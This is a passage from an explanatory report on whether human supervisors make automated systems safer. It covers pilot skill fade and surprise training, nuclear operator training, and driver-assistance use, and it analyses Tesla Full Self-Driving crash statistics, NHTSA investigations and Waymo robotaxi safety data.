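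An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes, except during the failures, whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when they used the autopilot, compared with 7 per cent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, but no more errors in hand-flying. The correlation with navigation errors was 0.56, which means mind-wandering accounts statistically for about 30 per cent of the differences between pilots in those errors. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

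Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds wander. That may be right, but a pilot who concentrates poorly would also make more errors on the day of the test, even if no skill had faded. The researchers also could not measure the loss directly, because they did not know how well each pilot had navigated years earlier.

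The results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected the feel for the controls to fade, but they fit her point about knowledge of the process much better. They don't settle her worry about later generations, because all 16 pilots had learned to fly without automation. Casner and colleagues warn that hand skills may not last as well if airlines and flying schools cut back on that early training.

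### Drills that everyone expects

In 2013 Stephen Casner and Richard Geven, with the airline pilot Kent Williams, published a test of how well pilots' emergency training carries over to unfamiliar situations. They gave 18 active 747 pilots three routinely practised emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies were presented as they are in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the work. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

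Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise more carefully. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls, in a moving simulator in the Netherlands. Each then met the same new stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, and half the pilots got the surprise first. For the expected stall, the researchers told pilots it would come at a landmark. For the surprise stall, pilots believed that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun, and the stall came as they looked down to rate how sick they felt.

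| Recovery step | Pilots who met the standard, stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to the stall warning and did not set it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

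Fourteen pilots met fewer of the standards when surprised than when warned, six met the same number, and none met more. Surprise raised their average response time from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of the increase was time they spent looking away from the displays. All of them recovered safely both with and without warning. Landman and colleagues had given them only a short practice session, and many fell short of the standards even when warned, so thorough training might make pilots more resistant to surprise.

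Landman and colleagues distinguish startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, from surprise, which occurs when information doesn't fit what a person thought was happening. A surprised pilot has to find a new explanation before choosing a procedure, which takes effort. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. In an announced drill, pilots can make that switch before the emergency starts.

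An announced drill therefore tests only part of what a real failure demands. Roughly,

chance of a correct response = chance of recognising the failure in time × chance of acting correctly once it is recognised.

Suppose pilots recognise 60 per cent of real failures in time and act correctly in 98 per cent of those cases. They then handle about 59 per cent of real failures correctly, but would score 98 per cent in a drill where they know which failure is coming. More drills of that kind could raise the share of real failures they handle correctly by only about one percentage point, while training that raised recognition to 80 per cent would raise it by nearly 20.

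Researchers in Delft tested this kind of training on twenty airline pilots, who spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that was unfamiliar to most of them. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated the same ones in blocks. The other ten got the failures in mixed order, with changing details and less warning. Then all twenty had to land with a failing engine and a weakened rudder, a combination none of them had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

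This large difference supports the safeguard view because it suggests that the right training can prepare people for failures they haven't rehearsed. But the test took place in the same session as the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts six months. The varied group had also taken longer to identify some failures during practice, so an airline that judged its training by how smoothly the sessions went might well choose the worse method.

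In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said that training helped them notice when they had lost their sense of which way was up.

### The practice each sector requires

| | Regular tests | Minimum recent practice | Training for rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline captain, United States | A proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator training in between | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Stalls, upsets and false speed readings, in a simulator |
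| Reactor operator, United States | An operating test every year and a written examination every two years | Five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts a quarter | Continuing training on a simulator of the plant |
| Private driver | Usually none after the first driving test | None | None |

Many American reactor crews spend about one week in every five or six in training. Airline pilots get less: one airline whose simulator sessions the ATSB observed ran a two-day programme twice a year. The content of pilot training has improved, though. Since 2019, all scheduled airlines in the United States have had to train their pilots to prevent and recover from upsets, according to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. European and American regulators also recommend that training include surprises, but an instructor can find it hard to surprise a crew who expect something to go wrong in the simulator.

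In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA also asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, and in 2022 it advised them to adopt a policy on manual flying. Neither document sets a minimum number of hours. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, points out that pilots have few opportunities to fly by hand, and suspects that poor understanding of the aircraft is a bigger problem than lost flying skill.

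Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing pilots under different manual-flying policies, so it is hard to know whether the policies work. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The New Indian Express' *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'* (2026) gives the expert opinion of Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, rather than a measurement.

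Casner and colleagues' results suggest that such policies may have pilots practise the wrong skill. A pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director exercises the skill that lasts best and leaves the navigating to the computer. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough even to keep pilots sharp at reading the instruments. To practise the skills that fade, pilots would have to work out their position and next step themselves, perhaps on an inexpensive desktop simulator.

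### What drivers lose

The evidence on drivers is much thinner. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers about their cars' assistance systems. Several felt their skills had declined, mostly in parking. One man's wife struggled to reverse park a borrowed car that had no camera, although she used to manage it. Another driver thought new drivers should learn without the systems.

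These are people's impressions of their own skill, and a parking camera is not a system that a driver supervises. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also cite a 2019 finding that may matter more. Drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to steering without it. If that is common, automation may damage drivers' habits of attention before their steering.

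Drivers may also fail to notice that they need practice. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an Australian simulator study in which people using automation rated their awareness higher than people driving by hand did, but took longer to react to hazards. The drive was only about six kilometres, so the study did not measure skill loss. To measure it, researchers would have to test people before they bought a self-steering car and again years later, and compare them with similar people who kept driving by hand. No such study seems to exist.

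American licensing officials have recommended teaching drivers what automation can and cannot do, but buyers do not have to learn it. George Nasser, who led the Australian study, thinks it unrealistic to expect people to train when they buy a car with new features, and would rather improve the displays. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes designing the assistance itself to teach, in tasks such as racing, where a student may corner cleanly on the ideal line but struggle after drifting wide. That student has most to learn away from the ideal line, so an assistant that always kept the car on it would prevent the most useful practice. According to the paper, relatively little research has gone into such assistance.

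### Whether training is the answer

Simulators already supply nearly all the practice pilots get with failures that designers can list. If each jet engine fails about once in 100,000 flying hours, a pilot who flies twin-engined aircraft for 20,000 hours can expect 0.4 engine failures in a career, and about two in three such pilots will never have one. Yet the pilots in the 2013 test handled the familiar version of this failure perfectly. The safeguard view is right for such failures, because training has replaced experience.

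Training prepares crews less well for failures nobody has listed in advance. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that airlines cannot train pilots for every event, and that surprises will become rarer and stranger as automation improves. Varied practice is the best available response, but many of the Halden crews, though well trained, were still slow when their instruments misled them.

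Bainbridge's point about cost also gets stronger as machines improve. Suppose an airline's 1,000 pilots each need three days of simulator training a year to cope with a kind of failure that happens ten times a year across the fleet. The airline pays for 300 days of training per failure. If engineers make the failure ten times rarer, the pilots need at least as much training as before, because they get even less real practice. But the airline now pays for 3,000 days per failure, so cutting the training would look like an obvious way to save money.

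Regulators can stop airlines and nuclear plants from making that saving because they license pilots and reactor operators and can inspect their training. They have no comparable control over private drivers, and nobody is required to replace the practice that drivers lose as Level 2 systems improve.

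## What the accident records show

A supervisor who is out of practice can still be part of a safer system if the machine improves faster than the supervisor gets worse. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues looked for this trade-off in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree ranges from low, when a machine only gathers and sorts information, to high, when it also chooses and carries out the action.

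The team ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, then measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 to +1. While the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it, and the average match was +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation tended to perform worse, with an average of −0.34 across only nine experiments. The harm seemed greatest when the machine began choosing the action instead of just supplying information. The average after a failure was then −0.90, but only two experiments tested this.

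Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in a complex workplace. In 2020 they reported finding no such trade-off among licensed operators in reactor simulators. The pattern is therefore fairly well supported for novices but much less certain for trained crews.

### How a worse rescuer can belong to a safer system

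Suppose engineers replace one machine with a more automated one that fails less often. The figures here are invented:

| Per million hours | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Machine failures | 60 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 80% | 40% |
| Rescues | 48 | 4 |
| Accidents | 12 | 6 |

The second supervisor performs far worse in an emergency, but accidents have halved, so both Bainbridge and the manufacturer could claim to be right.

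Accident counts alone don't show how much the supervisor contributes. Six accidents per million hours could come from 10 failures and a supervisor who catches 40 per cent of them, or from 600 failures and a supervisor who catches 99 per cent. Without the supervisor, there would be 10 accidents in the first case and 600 in the second. Telling these cases apart requires a count of the failures that supervisors catch, which hardly anyone keeps.

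### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so its crash rate measures how well the car and driver do together. Tesla says cars using it have about seven times fewer major collisions than the American average. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the average includes many old cars with no safety technology, and suggests comparing the system with newer Teslas that people drive by hand. The safety engineer Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made that comparison with Tesla's highway figures from November 2025:

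| Highway driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| American average, as Tesla estimates it | 1.5 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with safety features such as automatic braking | 5 million |
| Tesla using Full Self-Driving | 8.9 million |

Cars using the system did 5.9 times better than the average. But people driving newer Teslas by hand did 3.3 times better than the average, so the system can account for a factor of only about 1.8. Koopman doesn't trust even that figure, because the two groups may have driven in different conditions.

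The definition of a crash also affects the comparison with the average. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or similar device goes off. For the national average, it used crashes in which at least one car needed towing, which can happen in crashes too mild to set off an airbag. In a letter to NHTSA, two senators argue that this makes ordinary drivers look worse and that Tesla could have used federal figures for airbag crashes instead (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla considers the towing figures the closest match to its own, and says some limitations of the data, such as unreported crashes, may raise or lower the estimate.

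Tesla's separate national averages for highways and other roads are less informative than they look. The federal data had no comparable split, so Tesla divided the national rate in the proportions it saw among its own manually driven cars. This means the advantage of a manually driven Tesla over the average car must come out the same on both kinds of road. The advantage was also a factor of about 3.3 for all roads together in the February 2026 figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), but this agreement does not confirm the separate averages.

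Tesla's count of Full Self-Driving crashes may be missing some. Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was on within the last 5 seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In the simulator study by Azimi and colleagues, drivers needed 8.6 seconds after their first input to deal with a crashed car in their lane, so a driver who took over and then failed could easily crash after Tesla's 5-second window. Tesla also relies on the car to transmit the data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says the damage prevented transmission.

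Not all of Tesla's reporting errors have made Autopilot look safer. Tesla revised its older Autopilot reports partly because it had counted some crashes twice, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023).

### Who drives where

Drivers use Full Self-Driving disproportionately on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules, reports that 63 per cent of the system's 2025 mileage in North America was on highways, compared with 46 per cent for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. If other roads had three times as many crashes per mile as highways, a system only as safe as manual driving on each type of road would still have about a sixth fewer crashes per mile overall.

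Tesla deals with this by comparing each type of road separately. It found fewer major collisions with the system on, with reductions ranging from 40 per cent on small local roads to 69 per cent on main through roads.

This is better evidence than the comparison with the national average, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. If they drive by hand in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that the results are not causal estimates. Owners who use the system a lot may also drive more carefully than those who don't.

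A larger sample wouldn't remove the effect of differences in journeys and drivers. EVWire (2026) reports Tesla's figures for five European countries from April to July 2026. Cars using the system had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on highways, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million. At the manual rate, the first group would have had 8.6 collisions, and the chance of having none would be about one in 5,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but easier journeys or more careful drivers could still explain part of it.

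A fairer test would be to give the system to randomly chosen owners and count all their crashes, whether or not it was on. That count would include crashes after a takeover, and any that happened because drivers had lost skill or picked up bad habits. The closest existing evidence comes from insurers. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and a sister organisation studied Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those automatic braking already prevented, though the systems they studied were much less capable than Tesla's current one.

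### What American investigators have found

NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after the recall. It had examined 467 crashes in detail:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to.

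For 109 crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and at least 10 seconds in 19. Most drivers in the takeover experiments responded much faster than that, so the drivers in these crashes were probably not watching or were waiting for the car to act. This supports the nominal-supervision view, but the file contains only crashes, so it leaves out any driver who looked up after 4 seconds and braked in time.

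Since 2016, the agency has also sent special teams to nearly 50 crashes in which it suspected a Tesla was using driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*.

The open investigation most relevant to supervision concerns Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and this stage typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency found that the system failed to warn drivers when glare or fog obscured its cameras' view. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, says the investigation concerns whether the system alerts drivers with enough time to respond.

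Outsiders can't check much of this. In their letter, the senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes from the reports NHTSA publishes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with reports from this autumn. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a driver intervened too late, did the wrong thing or did nothing. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so even complete reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

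### A driver who overrode the system

The driver whose Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 had intervened before the crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), Full Self-Driving was engaged before he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room.

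The driver had told police that the software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out, that the street had a 30 mph limit, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and he may have pressed the pedal by accident. Either way, the car would very probably not have reached 70 mph on that street without his input, so his action seems to have turned an ordinary drive into a fatal one. The operators who shut off the pumps at Three Mile Island also made the accident worse by intervening.

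Such a crash is hard to classify. A database that records only whether the system was engaged could count it against the automation. Blaming the driver alone would ignore Tesla's choice to let drivers override the system's speed with the accelerator, as McGee also did in Florida. A driver may need to accelerate hard to avoid another car but doesn't need to drive at 70 on a residential street, so engineers could allow the burst of acceleration and still cap the speed.

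Investigators can't tell from one crash whether supervisors do more harm than good. They would need to compare the number of harmful interventions with the number of rescues, and they don't have either number.

### Cars with nobody supervising

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to rescue them or to press the wrong pedal. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without one. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

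| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and many of the 180 were rear-end collisions. It also weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which Tesla doesn't do with its national average.

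Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 per cent. The airbag figures are not adjusted in this way and still show a reduction of 82 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

Other limits matter more. The human figures cover only ordinary streets, so they can't show how Waymo's cars compare with people on freeways. The cities get little or no snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to compare deaths. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance. The human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo,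 partly addressed the problem of old cars by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models, and found that Waymo's had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

Independent researchers reached a similar result from an earlier, smaller sample. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries.

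The two analyses differ most in Austin, where Waymo found 84 per cent fewer injury crashes but IIHS, using a fairly small sample, found 4 per cent more crashes of all kinds. In San Francisco, Waymo found 90 per cent fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds. The analyses measured different things over different periods, so both may be right, but the gaps are a reason not to treat the 82 per cent figure as a constant.

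The result doesn't carry over to other companies' driverless cars either. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 of these cars. The petition involved no crashes.

On this evidence, unsupervised automation can do much better than ordinary human driving on city streets. The published rates don't show whether it does better than supervised automation, because Waymo's 82 per cent is relative to everyone on the road, Tesla's 40 to 69 per cent is relative to people in newer Teslas, and the two companies' cars were on different roads.

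### A rare count of rescues

In 2020, Waymo published an estimate of how many crashes its supervising drivers had prevented. It covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. Whenever drivers took over, engineers simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. The cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations produced another 29 that the drivers had apparently prevented.

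By this estimate, the supervisors prevented about 62 per cent of the 47 contacts. That supports the view that human supervision is a safeguard, at least when trained employees supervise immature software. The figure depends on how the engineers modelled other road users, and most of the contacts would have been minor. Still, a company that records every takeover could make the same estimate for its customers, though it would also have to publish the takeovers that went badly.

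### Airliners

Flying has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell nearly 40-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made crews dangerous. But engines, weather radar, collision warnings and training also improved over those decades, so the trend alone doesn't establish how much of the gain came from automation or from the pilots supervising it.

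According to Airbus's statistics, airliners with envelope protection have had far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the generation before them. This is only weak evidence for the protection itself, because the newer aircraft also have other improvements and Airbus has an interest in the result.

Aviation has better evidence about successful interventions than nuclear power or driving. In 2013 a working group of American regulators and industry experts published a large review of cockpit automation, based partly on observations made in the cockpit during thousands of ordinary flights. Pilots had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of those flights. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system depends on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene.

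Airlines made about 40 million flights in 2024, seven of which ended in fatal accidents. If crews still dealt with malfunctions on 20 per cent of flights, they did so on about 8 million that year. Many of these malfunctions must have been trivial, such as a faulty gauge with a working spare. The observers recorded what pilots did, but nobody knows how many of the flights would have crashed if the pilots hadn't acted. If it was one in 10,000, pilots prevented 800 crashes, and if it was one in a million, they prevented eight. Many of the malfunctions also had nothing to do with automation, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure how often pilots catch automation errors.

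### Why reactors have no useful accident rate

Only three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have severely damaged the cores of large nuclear power reactors. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000, even if every reactor were alike.

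That range is far too wide for judging what operators contribute. At the observed rate, the roughly 440 reactors now running would have a serious accident about every 15 years. If a new way of running control rooms halved the risk, detecting the change would take many decades of accident records, and the plants would have changed by then. The three accidents also had little in common. A tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima, whereas the Chernobyl operators were running a test with safety systems disabled.

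The industry therefore relies on simulator experiments and on less serious events. American plants must report every unplanned reactor trip, whether the operators or the automatic system started it. These reports come close to a count of interventions, but they can overstate or understate what operators contribute. An operator who trips the reactor two seconds before the automatic system would have looks like a rescuer, while someone who notices a drifting valve early and corrects it may leave only a line in the log. At Salem, everyone took the operators' first rescue for an ordinary manual trip.
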